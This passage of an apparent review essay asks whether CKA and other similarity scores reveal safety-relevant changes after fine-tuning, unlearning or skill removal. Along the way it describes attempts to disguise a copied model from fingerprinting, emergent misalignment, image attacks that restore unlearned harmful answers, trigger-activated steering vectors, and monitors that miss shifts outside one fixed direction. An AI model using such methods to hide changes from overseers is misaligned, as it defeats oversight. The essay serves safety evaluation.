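The choice of inputs probably contributes to these high scores. TruthfulQA doesn't require programs, proofs or Chinese text, and Merchant and colleagues had found that fine-tuning changes activations much more on text from the new task than on other text. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on film reviews, privacy questions, safety data and toxic statements, none of which require the descendants' new skills either. Descendants scored well above unrelated models on every set, although the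 gap shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on the toxic statements.

Researchers can also use CKA to recognize a descendant that has lost abilities. Pruning shrinks a model by removing some of its weights, and Zhang and colleagues could still identify Llama-2-7B as the source of models that had lost up to 90 percent of their weights. Some of these heavily pruned models predicted text very poorly.

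Another of their experiments gives better evidence that descendants keep some of the original model's knowledge. They trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-7B's activations at layer 18 to distinguish true answers from false ones, then applied it unchanged to other models. Reusing the same classifier is closer to how a model's own later layers use its activations than fitting a new one would be. Its accuracy was 80.0 percent on the original, 76.4 percent on Vicuna and 75.8 percent on the Chinese model, but only about chance (50 percent) on unrelated models. The descendants had evidently kept most of the original's way of representing truth and falsehood. Still, the classifier lost 12 percent of its advantage over guessing on Vicuna and 14 percent on the Chinese model, even though their CKA scores were 0.9985 and 0.9974.

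Zhang and colleagues also tried to disguise a copied model. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on a writing task while penalizing CKA between its output scores and the original's, but this didn't lower the similarity. When they dropped the writing task and trained only to reduce CKA, the similarity fell, but the model could produce little more than repetitions of "and". They conclude that nobody can evade detection this way without ruining the model.

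That conclusion seems too strong. Their penalty applied to the output scores, which directly determine what the model writes, so reducing similarity there was likely to damage the text. The fingerprint compares hidden layers instead. Davari and colleagues reduced CKA between the hidden layers of an image classifier with almost no loss of accuracy, and the OPT experiment doesn't rule out doing something similar with a language model.

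### Learning a task with changes near the output

When fine-tuning lowers CKA, the drop tends to come late in the network. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task. They updated all the weights and computed CKA between the fine-tuned and original models at every layer. In every model and task, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The paper gives a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for these layers, apparently the CKA scores themselves.

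The behavioral changes varied much more than this common pattern suggests. After training on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama-2-7B's score rose by 81 percent on SQuAD and by 28 percent on another question-answering test. Its scores fell by 67 and 88 percent on two translation tests, but by only 2 and 7 percent on two sentiment tests. A CKA curve that drops near the output would not show that the model had largely lost its ability to translate but kept its ability to classify sentiment.

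To find the source of the damage, Li and colleagues estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to a task. Keeping only the 400 most important connections preserved at least 90 percent of the model's performance. Training on one task tended to hurt another more when the two shared many components. When the team froze the shared components in two of the smaller models and trained the rest, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The lost skills therefore depended partly on a limited set of components, whereas CKA summarizes a whole layer.

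*SliceFine* proposes a reason why a model can learn a task without much internal change. The method trains only a narrow slice of a weight matrix, often a single row or column, and switches to another slice after about 500 steps. With only five to ten such switches, its accuracy is comparable to full fine-tuning on a range of language and image tasks. According to the paper, this works because pretrained activations already vary along the directions needed for new tasks, so a small change in the weights is enough to use them. This would also explain the high final-layer CKA that the paper reports for two of its tasks.

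In the theory behind this explanation, the directions with the most variance are the ones relevant to the task. If that were generally true, CKA would be well suited to detecting changes in a skill, because it gives those directions the most weight. But Lampinen and colleagues found a feature that was essential to a small network's output and explained only about 5 percent of the variance. The success of slice training shows that small weight changes can teach a task, but it doesn't show that the task relies on high-variance directions.

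### Robot-control models trained on different tasks

Robot-control models built on vision-language models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared four versions of one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, each fine-tuned on a different suite of simulated tasks. One suite varied the goal within a shared scene, and another varied the objects to pick up.

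At layer 16, about halfway through the model, the similarity between versions was 0.998 to 0.999. At the last layer it was 0.973 to 0.992. Grant and colleagues calculated these numbers by averaging each version's activations over 30 images and taking the cosine of the angle between the averages. CKA instead subtracts the average and compares what remains. The cosine could therefore be close to one even if fine-tuning had scrambled every difference between images. It would reflect a constant shift, which CKA ignores, only if the shift were large compared with the average activation or pointed in a different direction.

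The four versions probably have quite different skills, since Grant and colleagues cite tests in which robot-control models almost never succeeded when instructed to do a task outside their training. Similarity at the last layer fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 when they compared the OFT design with the original OpenVLA, which expresses movements as a sequence of tokens instead of continuous numbers. The output format affected the late layers more than the choice of tasks did.

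Another experiment from the same paper shows that the difference between skills may be small. A robot-control model called π0.5 completed the intended task in 139 of 150 attempts with the proper instruction, but in only 12 when a meaningless string of words replaced it. Adding a single direction to the activations of the meaningless words at one early layer raised this to 113, while a random direction of the same size gave 6. The effective edit added nearly the same vector each time, and CKA at that layer would miss most of such a change because it centers the activations. No single direction worked in SmolVLA, a smaller model, so the result doesn't hold for robot-control models generally.

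A skill can also fail when a model's activations are mostly intact. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation from a few learned features, on the original OpenVLA. The reconstructions captured 87 to 96 percent of the variance, but when the researchers substituted them for the real activations, the robot completed no tasks unless the substitution was at the last layer. OpenVLA represents each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 options, so a small error can change a token, and errors accumulate across the seven. The paper doesn't report CKA for this test, but losses spread over many small components would barely lower it.

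### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow subject sometimes changes behavior far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models trained on matched control data did not behave this way. Other researchers later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical or financial advice.

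Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied whether a model can move back and forth between the two states. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and tried the reverse order. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but strongly conflicted with human values.

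Training on risky advice made the model misaligned. Training on 40 examples of safe advice then reversed most of the effect, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues also tracked changes inside the model during training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices called adapters. Every few steps, they checked whether the adapter weights were still moving in the same direction or had turned back. Turner and colleagues had earlier described a sharp transition in these weights as misalignment emerged. Rao and colleagues did see a sudden turn near step 200, but it didn't match the model's behavior. The direction of movement oscillated throughout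 training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This measure differs from CKA in that it tracks weights instead of activations, and changes of direction instead of how far the model has moved from the original. The main results also come from one model and one set of financial advice. The experiment therefore cautions against treating any visible internal change as a sign of misalignment, but we can't infer from it what CKA would have shown.

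We can work out part of the answer for the smallest adapter they used, which had rank one. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output of the component it modifies. If the multiple is the same for every input, CKA at that point stays at exactly one. If it varies, only the variation counts. Suppose the added vector has an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, in a direction the activations did not use before, and the original activations lie at a typical distance of 30 from their mean. The new direction then has 1/900 of the original variance, and with D at 10,

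CKA ≥ 1 / √(1 + (1/900)² × 10) ≈ 0.99999.

The calculation shows that an adapter could shift every answer in the same direction with almost no effect on CKA at the layer where it acts. The lengths are invented, however, and later layers may amplify the addition.

The choice of test questions matters here too. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of how models handle harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful questions had hardly changed, so it would probably have passed a check that only tested refusals.

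### Unlearning across text and images

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a model. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models that accept text and images: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. They aimed to make known harmful answers less probable, make a fixed refusal to the same requests more probable, and keep answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

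Balaji and colleagues tested whether unlearning with text alone would also protect against harmful requests in images. In LLaVA, the share of image attacks that succeeded fell from 86 to 1 percent, yet the CKA between the original and retrained models on harmful images was still 0.95. They describe this as almost no change in the image representations and suggest that text training had moved a decision boundary near the output, which text and image inputs share.

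Their explanation may be right, but a score of 0.95 is compatible with a considerable change. The score may also have stayed high for a simpler reason. The training pushed the model toward the same refusal for every harmful request, which may have shifted the representations of all the harmful images by roughly the same vector. The researchers computed CKA separately for harmful and harmless inputs, so the score would not reflect a shift that all the harmful images shared.

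In five of the six cases, which were three models with unlearning on text or on images, lower CKA on the kind of input left out of training went with better protection on that kind of input. LLaVA was the exception. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for CKA, since the score usually agreed with a specific change in behavior. But six cases are few, and LLaVA's behavior had changed drastically.

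CKA was also more informative here than the size of the weight changes. Unlearning on text and unlearning on images changed the weights most in similar layers, mostly the last eight, but differed greatly in how well they carried over to the other kind of input. Balaji and colleagues concluded that the location of the weight changes couldn't explain this difference.

The researchers also attacked the text-trained models with pictures of written requests in eleven styles, including role-play, disguised wording and other languages. The earlier image attacks had used pictures of text in a single style.

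| Model | Text requests not refused, before and after unlearning on images | New pictures of text not refused after unlearning on text | Answers to those pictures that a safety classifier judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 74% → 40% | 69% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% → 3% | 58% | 19% |
| IDEFICS | 100% → 32% | 64% | 39% |

The last two columns differ so much because they use different measures of success. The middle column counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase, even if it is gibberish. The classifier in the last column is stricter, but in a separate check it missed about half the answers that human judges considered unsafe. By either measure, changing the style recovered some of the behavior that had seemed to be gone. LLaVA's 1 percent therefore applies to one kind of picture, and CKA on those pictures can't show whether the protection extends to others.

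### Subtracting a robot's skill

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed skills from a robot-control model by editing its weights. They took the weights of a version trained on one task, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted the weights it had before that training. The difference, called a task vector, represents what the training added. They then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the weights of a model that could perform all ten tasks in a simulated suite.

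Five of the ten skills could be largely removed while the robot's other skills partly survived. Three resisted removal, and trying to remove the remaining two disabled nearly everything the robot could do. After choosing the strength of each edit, the researchers retested the five successful edits from new starting positions. For each edit, the robot failed the target task in all 20 attempts. Its other nine skills kept an average of 52 percent of their original success rate, ranging from 78 percent for the best edit to 4 percent for the worst. Four of the five edits eliminated at least one skill that was supposed to survive.

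After suppression of a skill, mean CKA was still 0.89. That is high for a model that can no longer do something it used to do reliably, but it is far enough below 1 to allow the similarity table to change by about half its size. An average can also hide a much lower score among many high ones. Since the edits damaged other skills too, we can't attribute the drop from 1 to 0.89 to the target skill alone.

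Wang and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt any measure based on a single pass through the model. A robot's next camera image depends on the movement it has just made, so a small error can grow until the task fails. They therefore judge an edit by having the robot attempt the target task and every other task from start to finish. They also found that similarity between task vectors did not explain which other skills the robot kept after an edit.

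The change was also spread through the model. Applying the subtraction to only one group of neighboring layers left the target skill at 91 percent of its former success on average, while applying it at all depths eliminated the skill. Each partial edit was smaller than the full one, so this doesn't prove that the skill is spread out, but it does suggest that modest changes in many layers can combine to remove a behavior.

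### Whether a high score means the skill can return

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) interprets a high CKA between the original and unlearned models, despite changed output, as a sign that unlearning has suppressed the behavior and that it can return. On this view, the high score is useful evidence that the knowledge is still there, rather than a failure to detect an important change. Someone who wanted a dangerous skill back might then need only a little further training.

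Some of the evidence suggests that a skill can be suppressed without being erased. LLaVA had high CKA on harmful images, and a different style of picture brought back some of the harmful answers. Wang and colleagues retrained one suppressed robot skill, and their results were consistent with the behavior having been masked in a way that could be quickly reversed. Le and colleagues retrained an image classifier from scratch without one class, and its CKA with the original was low only on pictures of that class, which is what real absence may look like.

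But ordinary fine-tuning also produces high scores. The descendants of Llama-2-7B that Zhang and colleagues compared with the original scored 0.993, averaged over corresponding layers, though nobody had tried to make those models forget anything. LLaVA's score of 0.95 is lower than that. A high score after unlearning is informative only when compared with the score after a similar amount of harmless training.

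Averages over layers are particularly hard to interpret. Balaji and colleagues found CKA near 1 in the early and middle layers, with sharp drops only toward the end. If 28 layers of a 32-layer model score 1 and the last four score 0.5, the average is 0.94. Most of that average comes from layers that training barely affected, and those layers would have scored just as high if the last four had permanently lost the relevant knowledge.

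The interpretation also implies that recovery is less likely when CKA is low, but this did not hold for the three vision-language models. InstructBLIP's CKA began to fall earliest and fell furthest, yet new pictures of text got past its refusals 58 percent of the time, and the classifier judged slightly more of its answers unsafe than LLaVA's. Among the models whose refusals Kabir and Tiganj had removed, the abliterated ones had lower CKA than the reward-trained ones but were easier to repair. Editing a model's activations, attacking it with new prompts and retraining it test recovery in different ways, so these results don't refute the interpretation for retraining, but they make CKA a doubtful guide to recovery in general.

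A CKA score alone also can't distinguish a permanent loss of information from a reversible change. Deleting a minor component can remove information from a layer entirely, while a constant shift can be undone exactly, but both leave CKA near one.

Rapid relearning is more direct evidence that a skill has survived, but it also needs a control. *SliceFine* reports that pretrained models can learn new tasks when training changes only a few rows or columns of their weight matrices, so a model might recover a deleted skill quickly because it is good at learning. A similar model that never had the skill can serve as the control. If the unlearned model needs far fewer examples than the control to reach the same performance, it has probably kept something that helps it relearn the skill.

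## Finer comparisons of the same models

A similarity score reduces the comparison of two layers to one number. Comparing the parts of their activations separately might show a change that the score doesn't reflect. Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for splitting activations into parts.

### From directions to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

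Each w is the direction of one learned feature, each z measures how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. The SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, but it sets nearly all the z's to zero for any one token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then read the text that activates a feature to work out what the feature represents, such as Python code or apologies.

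Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used SAEs to compare Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, before and after further training. One version was trained on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, taken from the WildJailbreak data set. Chopra ran both models on 100 held-out examples and computed the cosine similarity between their activations at each token, then did the same for their SAE features. The SAE, which had 262,144 features, came from the original model and was kept fixed.

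If two vectors have the same length, their cosine determines the length of the difference between them, which the table also lists as a percentage.

| Layer | Cosine of activations | Difference | Cosine of SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 6% | 0.898 | 45% |
| 13 | 0.996 | 9% | 0.883 | 48% |
| 22 | 0.980 | 20% | 0.707 | 77% |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning. Some of the contrast comes from the cosine scale, because a similarity of 0.980 looks like almost no change but can mean that the vectors differ by a fifth of their length. Even so, the differences between the SAE features are much larger.

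As in the comparison of robot-control models, these cosines include the mean, which CKA subtracts. If every activation shares a constant part ten times as long as the part that varies, fine-tuning could replace the varying part completely and the cosine would still be 0.99. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which studies changes to a model's prompt instead of its weights, reports that for one method of adapting the prompt, subtracting the mean lowered the cosine with the original activations from 0.830 to 0.473. CKA therefore might not have been high for Chopra's models, even though the cosines were.

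### How much of the gap comes from the threshold

Chopra's SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its value falls below a learned threshold, so a small change near the threshold can switch a feature on or off. In an invented example, thirteen features have a threshold of 1. In the original model, ten have a value of 1.05 and three have a value of 0.95. Fine-tuning lowers three of the ten to 0.95 and raises the original three from 0.95 to 1.05. Before the SAE applies the threshold, the cosine between the two models' values is 0.998. Afterward, each model has ten active features, but only seven are active in both, and the cosine is 0.70.

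The effect is exaggerated in this example because every feature is close to its threshold. But the example shows that the score can drop from 0.98 to 0.71 without a large change in what the model represents. The model's later layers take the activation as input without applying the SAE's thresholds, so they may respond smoothly to a change that turns many SAE features on or off.

Adding random noise to the original activations would help separate the two explanations. If noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change also lowered feature similarity to about 0.71, the drop would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. Chopra does not report this control. The pattern held for smaller SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 features, so dictionary size is an unlikely cause, but those SAEs also use thresholds.

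Training on tasks other than safety also changed the features about as much, or more. After training on math problems, feature similarity at layer 22 was 0.708, almost the same as after safety training. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.557. The paper gives no refusal rates, and the original model already had chat training, so we don't know how much its refusals changed.

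Chopra also looked at which features changed. The method finds the main directions along which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts the original activations along them and records which features switch on or off. Another language model then sorts the features into categories using their published descriptions. At layer 7, only 2 of the 30 features listed for the safety-trained model fell into the safety category, and at layer 22 none of the 10 did. Most of the listed features were about reasoning, formatting or other subjects.

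Chopra infers from the totals of 30 and 10 that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes early layers more than late ones. However, the procedure lists the top ten features for each direction that stands out, so the totals show only that safety training produced three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Feature similarity fell much further at layer 22 than at layer 7 for every task, including safety training.

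Feature labels deserve some caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary is frozen at random values. When classifiers used the five most useful features to predict a property of the text, the frozen versions did only 3 to 8 percent worse. An SAE can apparently do well on such tests without having learned many meaningful features.

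An SAE trained on the original model may also stop fitting the fine-tuned one. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered CKA with the original to 0.40, a change large enough to notice without a finer tool. In the same paper, adding a penalty for moving away from the original activations kept the SAE's reconstructions accurate enough to compare the two models' features. The reconstruction error is worth checking before comparing features, because the features of a badly reconstructed activation may mean little.

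### Old features in new places

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, carried out that check by training SAEs on six pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applying them to the developers' chat versions of those models. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5 percentage points when the input changed from ordinary text to chat conversations, and by another 2 or 3 when the chat model replaced the pretrained one. The features learned from the pretrained models could therefore describe the chat models fairly well.

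Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active. To test this, they selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of all tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the pretrained model's activation was. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so the models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

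Keeping exactly 100 features has much the same problem as using a threshold, because a small change can move a feature from 100th place to 101st. These tokens also stood out under plain cosine similarity, so the analysis doesn't show that SAEs find changes a simpler comparison would miss. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a test of refusal in Gemma-2-2B.

Galichin and colleagues estimated the chat model's refusal direction in the usual way. They then ranked the SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests, once for the chat model and once for the pretrained model. The two top-64 lists shared only five features. From each list, they combined feature directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested each result on the chat model.

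| Direction used | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing it | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the chat model's 64 features | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Built from the pretrained model's 64 features | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without any edit, the chat model answered all the harmful requests safely. Removing the direction built from its own features worked as well as removing the refusal direction, even though the two matched poorly, with a cosine of 0.51. At that cosine, a vector along the refusal direction keeps 86 percent of its length after the edit. The features had evidently captured a part of the direction that matters for refusal, and neither the cosine nor the reconstruction error would have shown this.

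This is good evidence that features from a pretrained model can identify what a chat model uses to refuse. Some of the difference between the two lists may come from the chat format, though. The pretrained model doesn't have one, so the researchers read its activations at a newline and the chat model's at the end of the chat template. The experiment also covers one model acquiring refusal and doesn't test whether the same features would reveal a later loss of it.

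### Subtracting one model from the other

A much simpler method is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over many inputs. CKA discards this average difference when it centers each model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that it can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on.

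They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a layer halfway through the model, they averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens. They then interpreted these averages in two ways:

1. They converted each average into words, for instance by inserting it into a short prompt and recording which words the model predicted next. Depending on the type of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic.
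2. They added a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. A model with a hidden liking for cats, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, started writing about cats.

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had trained on, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

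| Information available to the agent | General subject found | Grade of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences were more useful than fifty questions, and choosing the inputs didn't require guessing the training topic. In earlier work with similarity scores, models had looked unchanged when tested on text unrelated to their training. Here, such text was enough because the shift appeared whatever the text was about.

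Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about baking can lower its error by favoring baking in every context. They tested this on three models by resetting the fine-tuned activations to the original model's values, but only along the direction of the shift. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply, but got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B, where unrelated edits of the same kind also did some damage.

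The shift is also easy to weaken. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of both, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably, though the models still learned many of the false facts. One small Llama model learned them less well with this mixture. A developer who mixes in ordinary text can therefore train a model to hold a new belief that this method may miss.

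Broad chat training left little or no trace, and specialized training of vision-language models left a weaker trace than narrow training did. Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrowly trained test models as representative of ordinary fine-tuning, because a detection method can look better on them than it would in practice. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building such models. Their warning is also relevant to several refusal experiments, including those that train on ten harmful examples. None of the 33 models was trained specifically to stop refusing, so it is unclear how visible a trace such training would leave.

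### Training that adds nearly the same vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) bears on why narrow training would produce a constant shift. The study examined the small adapters that LoRA training adds to a model, using Gemma 3 12B trained on tasks that produce surprisingly broad learning. In one task, the model repeatedly chooses the risky option (or the safe one) in made-up scenarios and can afterward describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious. In another, it learns the distances from an unnamed city to other cities and can then name the city.

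An adapter at a single layer often worked as well as adapters at every layer. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding multiples of one direction even on unrelated text. The multiples could differ in size and sign, so the shift wasn't exactly constant.

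They then discarded the adapter and trained a single fixed vector to add to the activations. This vector matched or outperformed the LoRA adapters on the tasks about risk, cities and mathematical functions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses the same method of extracting a vector from an adapter to reproduce fine-tuned behavior.

A fixed vector can even produce behavior that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so it has an effect only when the trigger is present. Centering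 would completely remove the vector at the layer where it is added. Later layers process prompts with and without the trigger differently, so similarity scores at those layers could still fall.

For cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name that stood for the hidden city or function, so an average over other text would not contain it. Training with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but had similar effects. A monitor that checks one direction chosen in advance could therefore miss such a change.

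### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Monitoring the refusal direction, or protecting it during training, is most attractive if safety occupies a part of the model that other abilities don't need. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute that such a part exists, based on five Llama and Qwen models. An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*.

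Ponkshe and colleagues began by subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, which gives the change that alignment made. The largest directions of that change are a natural candidate for a safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay within the candidate subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of both updates, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful one.

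The subspace influenced behavior more than a random subspace of the same size did, for both kinds of training. In Llama-2 7B, a quarter of the directions gave these results.

| Part of the fine-tuning update kept | Harmfulness after harmful training (1 to 5) | Math accuracy after math training |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 1.74 | 20% |
| Random quarter of the directions | 1.91 | 23% |
| Top quarter of the alignment directions | 2.34 | 24% |
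| All | 3.41 | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are directions of general learning, which amplify both useful and harmful training. In this model, they boosted harmful training more than math training, so they may have some connection with safety, though not an exclusive one. When the researchers removed the same directions from an update trained on a mix of harmful examples and math problems, harmfulness and math ability fell together.

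The test on activations used 5,000 math problems and two equally large sets of harmful prompts. For each set, it identified the directions that accounted for most of the activations' size, then measured how much those directions overlapped between sets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. This shows that harmful prompts don't occupy a large separate region of activation space. It is weak evidence about a single refusal direction, because the measure averages over all the directions it keeps. If two sets share 99 of 100 directions, the overlap is at least 0.99 even if the last direction is completely different.

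Ponkshe and colleagues accept that editing one direction can control refusal in a given model, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions form a stable, safety-specific subspace that keeps its role through further training. The models that Kabir and Tiganj altered are consistent with that distinction. Reward training kept much of the separation along the refusal direction but changed how the models used it.

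### Protecting the refusal directions during training

RefusalGuard, the training method that Asif and Amiri propose, puts the idea of a protected subspace to practical use. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns small edits to its activations. Before training, it estimates a few refusal directions in the original model. It then minimizes

task error + λ × (squared length of the edit's part along the refusal directions).

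λ sets the penalty for edits that move activations along the protected directions, while movement in all other directions is not penalized. Asif and Amiri varied λ on Llama-3.1-8B. Drift in the table is 0 if the refusal directions re-estimated after training span the same subspace as before, and 1 if they are all perpendicular to that subspace.

| λ | Drift of the refusal directions | Harmful requests that succeed | Score on ordinary tasks |
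|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

Drift and harmful compliance had already risen together during ordinary fine-tuning. Here, the researchers intervened on the directions and harmful compliance fell, which is stronger evidence that drift contributes to it. A control that penalized the same number of random directions would strengthen the evidence further, since any penalty restricts what the model can learn, including from harmful examples.

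RefusalGuard also helped when the training data was harmless. After ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, 33 to 38 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 4 to 5 percent under RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the medical questions was 79.2 percent with LoRA and 77.5 percent with RefusalGuard.

The harmfulness ratings are hard to reconcile with the success rates. After training on ten harmful examples, the Llama model protected by RefusalGuard reportedly refused 99 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, yet 21 percent of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. That share was 67 percent after LoRA training, so RefusalGuard helped by either measure, but possibly by much less than the refusal rate suggests.

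Ponkshe and colleagues tested large subspaces of the weights, while Asif and Amiri protect a few directions in the activations, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The small drop in performance on ordinary tasks suggests that the protected directions overlap only a little with what the model uses for those tasks. An overlap that small allows a useful defense, even if the directions also serve purposes other than safety.

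### The shape of the activations

A last approach examines the overall shape of the activations and ignores individual directions. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt's activation as a point. Persistent homology connects any two points closer than a chosen distance, then gradually increases that distance and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Comparing these records at successive stages of training shows how fast the shape is changing.

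They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. The shape changed most early in training. In the three models with no earlier chat training, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 percent despite a large internal change. In Phi-3, which already had chat training, refusal rates rose to between 8 and 40 percent.

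The three models' behavior did change in other ways, since their next-word predictions shifted during training. They also rarely refused requests to begin with, so their refusals had little room to fall. The result is a reason not to assume that an internal reorganization changes safety, but it doesn't show that the reorganization had no effect. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* gives a simpler example: padding a prompt reproduced much of the internal change caused by useful prompts but didn't improve task performance.

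Persistent homology can also miss changes that CKA detects. It depends only on the distances between points, so adding the same vector to every activation or rotating them all together doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on which point belongs to which prompt. In the scrambled toy layer, the fine-tuned model's activations are the same four points as the original's, but with the points for the poem and the threatening letter swapped. Linear CKA for that layer was 0.988, but persistent homology would show no difference.

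## What a score near one can show in a safety check

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service conversations and compares it with the original on a set of prompts. Linear CKA is 0.99 or higher at every layer, and the developer concludes that the model still refuses harmful requests. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The score is near one on the comparison inputs.
2. So the geometry of the activations has barely changed on those inputs.
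3. So the later layers compute nearly the same thing as before.
4. So the model still refuses what it used to refuse.

### Where the inference can fail

A layer can have a CKA of exactly 1 with its original version even if fine-tuning shifted its activations by a constant, rotated them or reversed a direction. A score of 0.99 also allows the loss of a low-variance direction on which refusal may depend. Li and colleagues follow a common reading when they describe a CKA of 1 as a sign that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged. That reading is correct only if fine-tuning made none of these changes, and the score can't show whether it did. Because a fine-tuned copy's dimensions still correspond to the original's, the developer can check by subtracting one activation matrix from the other and looking at the size of the difference.

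Even if the activations have barely moved, the model may produce different outputs from them. Fine-tuning may have changed the later layers' weights, or the model's original choice may have been so close that a small change in the activations reverses it. For example, suppose that a language model refuses when its reply starts with "Sorry" and complies when it starts with "Sure". The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable. In the original model, the logit for "Sorry" is 2 higher than the logit for "Sure" on harmful prompts and 4 lower on harmless ones. If fine-tuning lowers "Sorry" by 3 relative to "Sure" on harmful prompts and changes nothing else, "Sure" has the higher logit on both kinds of prompt.

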